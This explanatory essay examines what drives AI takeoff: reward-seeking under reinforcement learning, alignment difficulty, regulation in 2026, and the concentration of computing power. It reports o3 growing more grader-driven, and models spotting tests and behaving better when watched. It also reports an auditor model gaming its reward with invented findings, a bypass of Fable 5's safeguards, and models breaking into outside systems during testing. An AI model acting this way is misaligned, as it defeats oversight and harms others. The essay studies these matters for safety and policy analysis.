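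A trait can spread even if it earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated. If no action had the trait to begin with, training couldn't change its frequency.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. The researchers tested it on different training pipelines and models, and intend it for comparing and testing arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

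Varied training, for instance, might favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose a run has 1,000 batches. If they all use one kind of task, a trick specific to that task and a habit of working out what the grader rewards could each get 1,000 batches of practice. If the batches are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, a trick specific to one kind gets only ten batches of practice, but the habit could still get 1,000.

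Developers who want a general-purpose system have good reason to vary its training. If varied training favours reward-seeking, it could both bring advanced AI sooner and make it harder to align. Rapid progress and difficult alignment would then tend to occur together because they had a common cause, even if speed had no effect on difficulty.

### What happened as o3's training continued

A model that seeks its grader's approval acts just like one that seeks to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed the grader and the developers wanted. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

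The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 trials.

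| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's by almost 70. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. The late version's honesty seemed to depend on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

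The researchers also tested neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to anything they read in the documents.

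This is good evidence that more reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to seek reward, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Released models also get safety training, which this run left out. The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have done less to encourage reasoning about graders, or the o3 result may depend on details of OpenAI's methods.

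Someone who thinks difficulty is independent of speed can accept all of this evidence. The experiments compared models and amounts of training, but none varied the arrival date while keeping the method the same. They suggest that the choice of method is a driver of difficulty, and speed matters only if it affects that choice. Competition might push developers towards quick and careless methods. But extra time wouldn't necessarily lead to better ones, because developers could spend it on more reinforcement learning of the same kind, which would make alignment harder if the o3 result is typical.

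Some of the difficulty may also be common to every route. Any method that trains a system on judgements of its work, whether by people or programs, will sometimes reward work that only looks right.

### Successive models and suspected tests

If alignment gets harder as AI improves, newer models might misbehave more often, but the available figures don't form a consistent series. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning became more common during training. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders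 in 30–32% of transcripts. The 5% and 30–32% figures measure different things in different settings, so the gap between them doesn't show whether newer models behave better.

Repeating one test on every new model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because newer models may be better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the situations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognises a quarter of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 30%. If its successor recognises nine tenths of them, the measured rate will fall to 4%, even if the new model behaves just as badly in real use.

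Højmark and colleagues give examples of models doing this in reward-seeking tests. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. This could reflect loyalty to the user or an attempt to please whoever designed the test. The researchers planted beliefs through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem, since a belief the model already holds is less suspicious than an odd instruction in its prompt. A model can still suspect that the coding task itself is a test. In some settings the models also rarely recalled the planted beliefs, which could make reward-seeking look weaker than it was.

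Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) goes further and says that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo now prioritises studying how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behaviour, and uses tests of current models mainly to suggest hypotheses. Comparing versions of a model from a single training run is more informative about alignment difficulty than comparing finished products, because fewer things change between them.

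### If AI does alignment research

AI could weaken the link between takeoff speed and research time by doing some of the research itself. In the earlier example, a one-year takeoff gave five teams a fifth as much time as a five-year takeoff. But suppose takeoff is fast because AI has made all researchers, including those who work on alignment, five times as productive. The teams then do

5 teams × 5 × 1 year = 25 team-years

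This is as much as the teams would do in five years without AI. If AI speeds up their work by a factor of s and shortens takeoff by the same factor, the two effects cancel out, and takeoff speed doesn't affect whether the teams finish in time.

The two effects cancel exactly only if AI helps alignment research as much as it helps capability research. Suppose again that alignment research includes three years of steps that must happen in order. If AI only doubles the speed of those steps, they still take a year and a half, which is longer than a one-year takeoff. AI may also be less useful for alignment because it is easier to check whether a model has succeeded at a programming task than to check its motives.

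In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models, but had trouble checking its findings. They first rewarded it for finding concerning behaviour in existing models, then tried a pass-or-fail reward for investigating models in which they had used secret instructions to plant a hidden behaviour. Haiku gamed both rewards, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established.

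Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. After this training, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, scored 68.0 for audit quality.

The experiment shows that AI can take over a useful part of alignment research, at least when researchers can check the results, as they could here because they knew what they had planted. It is much harder to tell a correct audit from a merely convincing one when a new frontier model has a fault nobody knows about, and the first two attempts show how readily training can reward audits that are merely convincing.

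AI's contribution also depends on how well developers have aligned the AI that does the research. A reward-seeking AI would produce whatever its graders accept. If alignment is easy, trustworthy AI could soon finish the research, but if it is hard, AI's help may become unreliable when people need it most. How much AI can help also depends partly on preparation. Barnett and Scher ask which "ready-to-go" research a national AI project should give to AIs once they can automate safety research. Problems with checkable answers are natural candidates, but people need time before takeoff to identify them and set up the checks. An early takeoff would therefore still make alignment harder, even if AI later did most of the research.

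### How alignment affects the speed of AI

Alignment also affects how fast AI advances. Rosu and Wang note that developers increasingly use automated audits when they evaluate models before release. A bad result could lead a company to delay a model or restrict its use. Some alignment failures also make models less useful to customers, such as when a coding agent makes the tests pass without making the program work. If developers fixed such faults, more people would pay for AI, and the revenue could fund more computing power, which could speed up progress.

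A hard alignment problem might slow AI down if the failures are obvious, but not if good test results hide them. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment evaluations and then behave differently where oversight is weak or absent. Its developer would have no obvious reason to delay it, and legislators would have no incident to respond to until people had begun to rely on it.

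The influence would be strongest under the halt that Barnett and Scher propose, which would last until researchers were justifiably confident that development could safely resume. The amount of alignment work would then largely determine when superintelligence arrived. With the five teams from the earlier example, governments would have to maintain the halt for two years if the problem took 10 team-years to solve, and for forty years if it took 200.

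## Does regulation steer AI development or react to it?

An international halt to AI development would make regulation one of the strongest drivers on the list. The opposite view is that regulation is a downstream consequence. Governments act only when AI alarms them, on this view, so anyone who could forecast the technology could also forecast the rules. Testing these views requires separate questions about the demand for rules, their adoption and their effect on developers. Alarming AI may create demand without determining which rules governments adopt, and the adopted rules may have little effect on developers.

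### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to help them defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order the most significant step the US had yet taken to restrict access to advanced AI.

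The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. CyberScoop also traces the controls to Amazon's report. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in playing the report down, but if its tests were right, officials were responding to what they feared Fable could do rather than to a new ability the researchers had unlocked.

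Politics may also have contributed to the order. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described it as a major escalation in the company's growing showdown with the Trump administration. A government on better terms with Anthropic might have asked for a fix before ordering a suspension.

The effect on access is much clearer than the cause. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. It still withdrew Fable 5 within hours. Since Anthropic disputed the grounds for the withdrawal, it acted because of the order, so regulation passes the intervention test on access.

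By 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the directive. None of the changes limited how capable the company's next model could be.

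### One alarm, two executive orders

Demand for federal oversight had been growing since April, when Anthropic decided that an earlier version of Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a blog post, traces the executive order of 2 June to that decision. Even if that is right, it explains only why there was an order, not what it contained. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note, reports that President Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version twelve days later. AI's ability to attack computer systems can't have changed enough in that time to account for the difference.

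The final order set up a voluntary scheme. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order may lengthen some release schedules, but the directive issued ten days later changed a developer's behavior far more.

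### Inquiries after the summer's break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations, also during testing.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. By mid-October the FTC had issued subpoenas, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the subpoenas ran to 50 pages for each company and covered incidents,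 safeguards and marketing. The FTC could do all this without a new AI law because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs models, but the inquiry hadn't yet required any such changes. Anthropic did change its security and alignment work and planned an independent review with METR, but it presented these steps as a response to the break-ins. Because the break-ins gave the FTC a reason to investigate and Anthropic a reason to improve its security, the improvements are poor evidence that the inquiry worked.

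Claims about public opinion have the same problem. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* places the subpoenas amid mounting public concern about AI. That concern may have pushed the agency to act, or the same news may have worried both officials and the public. Telling these apart would require a case where concern rose without an incident, or where an incident occurred and the public ignored it. The June directive is close to the second case, because the government issued it three days after Fable's release, before most people could have formed a view about Amazon's findings. Public pressure can therefore hardly have been the main cause.

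Companies also create and weaken demand for regulation. Officials reportedly edited the June order in response to industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, with the same rules for every frontier developer. A company already paying for strong safeguards has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. Public opinion may have more influence over several years, through elections, than it has on what an agency does in a given month.

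### What the EU had already decided

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the break-ins can't have caused it. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This was only days after the disclosures, and a European association of small technology firms, quoted by Tech Policy Press, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded with silence.

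The European Commission had to wait for the Act's timetable before it could use its powers, and it first used them in response to the break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. On 6 December it was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations might open that month or in January.

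Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins because its research exemption includes the tests in which the models escaped. If they are right, it would also not cover a large part of any takeoff, because AI systems would be improving their successors inside laboratories before anyone put the results on sale. The power to restrict sales is also limited, since a developer shut out of the European market would lose revenue but could keep training models elsewhere.

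Enforcement also takes people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Staffing depends on European budgets rather than AI progress. A strict law with too few inspectors may have less effect than a modest one with enough.

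### A law that loosened as AI improved

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In September 2025 the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, opposed delaying the Act, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay. The Council of the EU gave the delay final approval at the end of June 2026, so the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

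AI did not become less capable over those months, and METR's findings suggest that progress sped up, so changes in capability don't explain why the EU postponed its deadline. One practical obstacle was that the technical standards companies would need to follow were not ready. The delay was also part of a wider political programme to simplify European law. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects that include farming, chemicals and defence.

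Someone who thinks regulation is downstream could reply that AI progress caused the delay by making Europe afraid of falling behind. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes fierce competition in AI that often overshadows safety concerns. But if faster AI progress can explain both stricter and looser rules, it doesn't predict which will come next, so a forecaster would also need to know something about European politics.

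The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and the same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban is easier to see as a reaction to how people were using AI.

### Elections, traditions and rivals

Elections are the clearest influence on AI regulation from outside AI. In January 2025, the month he returned to office, Trump issued an executive order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Federal policy changed between the last week of one presidency and the first week of the next, while AI stayed much the same. Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities up to 2030 would not reveal who will win the 2028 presidential election.

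Ideology affects how officials interpret the same evidence. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says that Trump championed a hands-off approach for much of his second term, but that this shifted slightly as worries about safety grew. An administration that had initially favoured mandatory testing might have gone further after the same events.

Legal traditions affect which tools regulators have. Europe wrote a general law on AI and phased it in over years. The US government has relied on its existing powers over exports and consumer protection. After the July break-ins, European officials therefore asked how the companies contain and test their models, while the FTC was looking for harm to consumers. US states can also pass their own AI laws. The Justice Department has joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, and a draft bill from members of both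 parties would temporarily override some other state laws.

Rivalry between states can lead governments to restrict AI or to promote it. The June directive was aimed at foreign users, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its end, he said the review would strengthen American leadership in AI. Export controls on chips have a similar rationale. Barnett and Scher describe one future in which the US government races to build advanced AI itself, and another in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

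None of these influences is completely separate from AI. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, so they doubt that a light-touch approach can last. But elections, ideology and legal traditions have long histories of their own, and they leave a lot of room for governments to respond differently to the same technology.

### Slowing down on purpose

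People who propose a slowdown treat regulation as a way to steer AI development. Barnett and Scher distinguish a halt from an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to impose one. They want governments to build the switch before agreeing to use it. This fits the distinction between demand for regulation and its adoption, because a government that can already monitor chips and enforce limits can act at once if demand appears suddenly after a disaster.

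Their plan is also partly reactive, since they say a halt would come only if there were enough political will. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high under either a national race or the light-touch approach. But they favour a halt, and their ratings apply to one that works. The ratings don't show how likely a halt is to happen.

The AI Futures Project has also moved from forecasts to proposals. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for domestic regulation, in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of September. The group's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is conditional on no such slowdown, though readers can easily mistake it for an unconditional prediction.

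Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that in 50 of 100 possible worlds AI is on course to reach the milestone in 2027, and in the other 50 it isn't. Governments notice the rapid progress and slow development in 20 of the first 50 worlds, which prevents the milestone that year. They do nothing in the rest. The milestone then arrives in 30 worlds, so the unconditional probability is 0.3. There are 80 worlds without a slowdown, and the milestone arrives in 30 of them:

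P(2027 | no slowdown) = 30/80 = 0.375

If some outside force prevented every slowdown, the milestone would arrive in all 50 of the fast worlds:

P(2027 | do(no slowdown)) = 50/100 = 0.5

The two answers differ because governments in this example slow AI down only when it is advancing quickly, so the absence of a slowdown is a sign of slower progress. A forecaster who says "in 2027, unless governments intervene" usually means the second probability, 0.5. Multiplying it by the overall chance of no slowdown gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is too high because slowdowns are more likely than average when AI is advancing quickly. Regulation in this example reacts to AI progress and also prevents 40% of the early arrivals.

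### Will a government block a release?

In a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

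Panellists who expected an early restriction cited the powers that the EU would gain in August and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. Mythos therefore supports both sides, because it shows that a model can be dangerous enough to restrict and that a government may not need to restrict it.

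Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its directive on Fable and Mythos, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the same order had arrived on 8 June, it could have settled the question four years before the panel's median date. The directive is probably still strong evidence of how willing governments are to intervene. If a developer postponed a release after voluntary government testing, that wouldn't count either unless the government required the delay.

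### Can takeoff outrun the law?

When AI progresses quickly, governments have more reason to act but less time to do it. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long different responses take.

| Response | Measured from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release of the models | 3 days |
| US order on voluntary testing | Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos | 1–2 months |
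| EU requests for information | Disclosure of the break-ins | 2–3 months |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | Commission's proposal | About 7 months |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | First proposal of the AI Act, in April 2021 | Over 5 years |

If an alarming event happens halfway through a four-year takeoff, governments have two years left, enough for everything in the table except a new law on the scale of the AI Act. If the takeoff lasts six months, they have three months left. They could still issue an order, set up a voluntary scheme or ask for information, but even an amendment like the EU's postponement would arrive too late.

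LEAP's forecasters recognised both effects. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, and some expected warning events to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly each varies with speed. In the invented example below, the chance of timely regulation is the chance that strong demand for it arises, multiplied by the chance that governments then act in time.

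| Takeoff | Strong demand | In time, given demand | Timely regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Moderate | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Fast | 90% | 20% | 18% |

In this example, timely regulation is most likely after a moderate takeoff, because a slow one alarms too few people and a fast one is over before governments can respond. If legislatures had passed emergency powers in advance, and this raised the 20% to 80%, the last row would become 72% and a fast takeoff would be the most likely of the three to bring timely regulation. Whether speed helps or hinders regulation therefore depends on what governments have prepared.

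The 90% also depends on people outside the laboratories being able to see what is happening. Officials learned of the Fable bypass from Amazon's researchers, and they could test for it because the model was on sale. If a company used its best models only for its own research, there might be no outside researchers to warn officials, and demand could stay low until takeoff was nearly over.

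## What makes computing power concentrated, and what follows from it?

Oversight of AI depends partly on how many organisations can build the most capable systems, because officials could monitor five laboratories far more easily than five hundred. That number depends on who holds computing power. But measures of concentration often give different results, because a company can own chips or rent them, and a country can host foreign-owned chips.

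### Owners, tenants and borders

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

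| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, about 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The five firms shared this compute almost evenly. A standard measure of evenness is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each firm's share of the group's total. It comes to 4.5 here, and would be 5 if the firms were equal.

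That could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration, based on recent growth rates, in which their combined share rises from 20% to about 80% in five years.

The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide.

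### How close are the followers?

The number of developers at the frontier depends on how close to the top score a developer must be to count. In Epoch AI's capability scores from May 2026, OpenAI led with 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta were within five points, the Chinese developer Moonshot was within eight, and Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten. So at least four, five or seven developers were near the frontier, depending on the cutoff, but the scores are too uncertain to make these counts exact. The leading country is clearer, as every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

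Another measure is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model on public sale had first matched each open model's score. The table compares his results with Epoch AI's general index, the index of hacking skills in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*.

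| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open models on Epoch AI's general index, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the hacking index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of the variation comes from timing. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the lag then grew by one day each day. A developer that released a model every 90 days, always 64 days behind, would have an average lag of 109 days. The gap between public and private benchmarks is more worrying, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the most often quoted figures.

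Chips are much more concentrated than capability. Even a lag of ten months looks small next to the difference in resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

### Why large developers get larger

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that this high fixed cost, combined with a low cost per use, pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar argument and predicts that a few companies will dominate decisions about general-purpose AI.

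Since 2023 the cost of serving customers has grown, which weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. Suppose a rival did as much research as OpenAI but had a tenth of its customers. Its compute per customer would be

(0.5 × 10) + 0.5 = 5.5

times OpenAI's. If research took nine tenths of OpenAI's compute, the figure would be 9.1. A large developer still has a considerable advantage, but a smaller one than if serving customers cost almost nothing.

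Returns to scaling determine whether an early lead grows. Suppose one developer has twice its rival's compute, each earns revenue proportional to its compute raised to the power e, and both spend all their revenue on the next round's compute. After one round, the ratio of their compute is 2^e. If e is 1.2, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.3, 2.7 and then 3.3. If e is 0.8, it falls to 1.7, 1.6 and then 1.4 as the rival catches up. Strong technical returns and customers' willingness to pay extra for the best model both raise e. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, which lowers e whatever the scaling curve looks like.

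The shortage of computing power also favours rich buyers. In May 2026 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The price of renting chips had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that rising chip costs could price out scientists. A new rival to OpenAI would also have to find a comparable supply of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

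### Taiwan's factories and Washington's licences

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC built its position making chips for phones and computers, long before anyone trained a large language model, so scaling returns, AI timelines and AI regulation played no part in it. Because factories take years to build, forecasters can treat the location of chip manufacturing as given until at least the end of the decade. After that, money from AI may have paid for enough factories elsewhere to change it.

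An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would affect concentration, because existing owners would keep their chips while newcomers would find it very hard to buy any. But the total supply of new chips would also collapse, so it would be hard to separate the effects of concentration from the effects of the shortage.

US export controls turn the concentration of computing power into a national advantage. They limit China's access to advanced chips and to what Huawei needs to make its own, particularly fast memory. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these differences mean Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

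The controls depend on decisions that officials can reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would add one and a half times the total compute China had at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July 2026 he told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

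Computing power also reaches China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule tightening limits on chip sales to data centres in other countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

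While chips are scarce, export controls mostly change who gets them. CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. If so, a ban concentrates compute in the United States without doing much to slow AI progress worldwide.

### How followers keep up with fewer chips

Better algorithms make any given level of capability cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But leaders can use better algorithms too, so a tenfold advantage in compute remains tenfold. What changes is how much time that advantage is worth. Suppose every developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, with five times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's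 current level after

log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. Faster progress shortens the lag, even though the follower is no closer in compute.

Some followers save more compute than a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would explain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5 used about eleven times as much training compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. At the threefold rate, better algorithms would account for a factor of only about 1.7 over that time. Better data could account for some of the rest. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers cleaned and selected its training data well.

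Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could account for more. It lets anyone who can use the leader's product gain some of the capability the leader used its compute to develop. Because the follower needs a leader to copy, distillation can narrow a gap but can't by itself put the follower ahead. It also becomes much harder if the leader stops selling its best models.

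Open weights spread capability further, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Cheap substitutes like these could reduce the profits that pay for the largest training runs. The effect was still small in 2026, when China's six leading AI firms earned about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

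### Would fewer developers find it easier to agree?

One argument for concentrating computing power is that an agreement among fewer developers is more likely to hold. Suppose developers agree to limit dangerous training runs, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%, with five developers and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, with twenty. Fewer developers also means fewer sites to inspect.

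The weak point is the assumption that each developer's chance of complying stays at 90%. When only three developers remain, each may expect cheating to win it the whole market. If that expectation cut each one's chance of complying to 60%, all three would comply only 22% of the time. The gap between rivals also matters. A leader that is four months ahead and pauses for four months loses its lead if its followers keep up their pace. Followers that depend on distillation might slow down too, so the leader could keep some of its lead.

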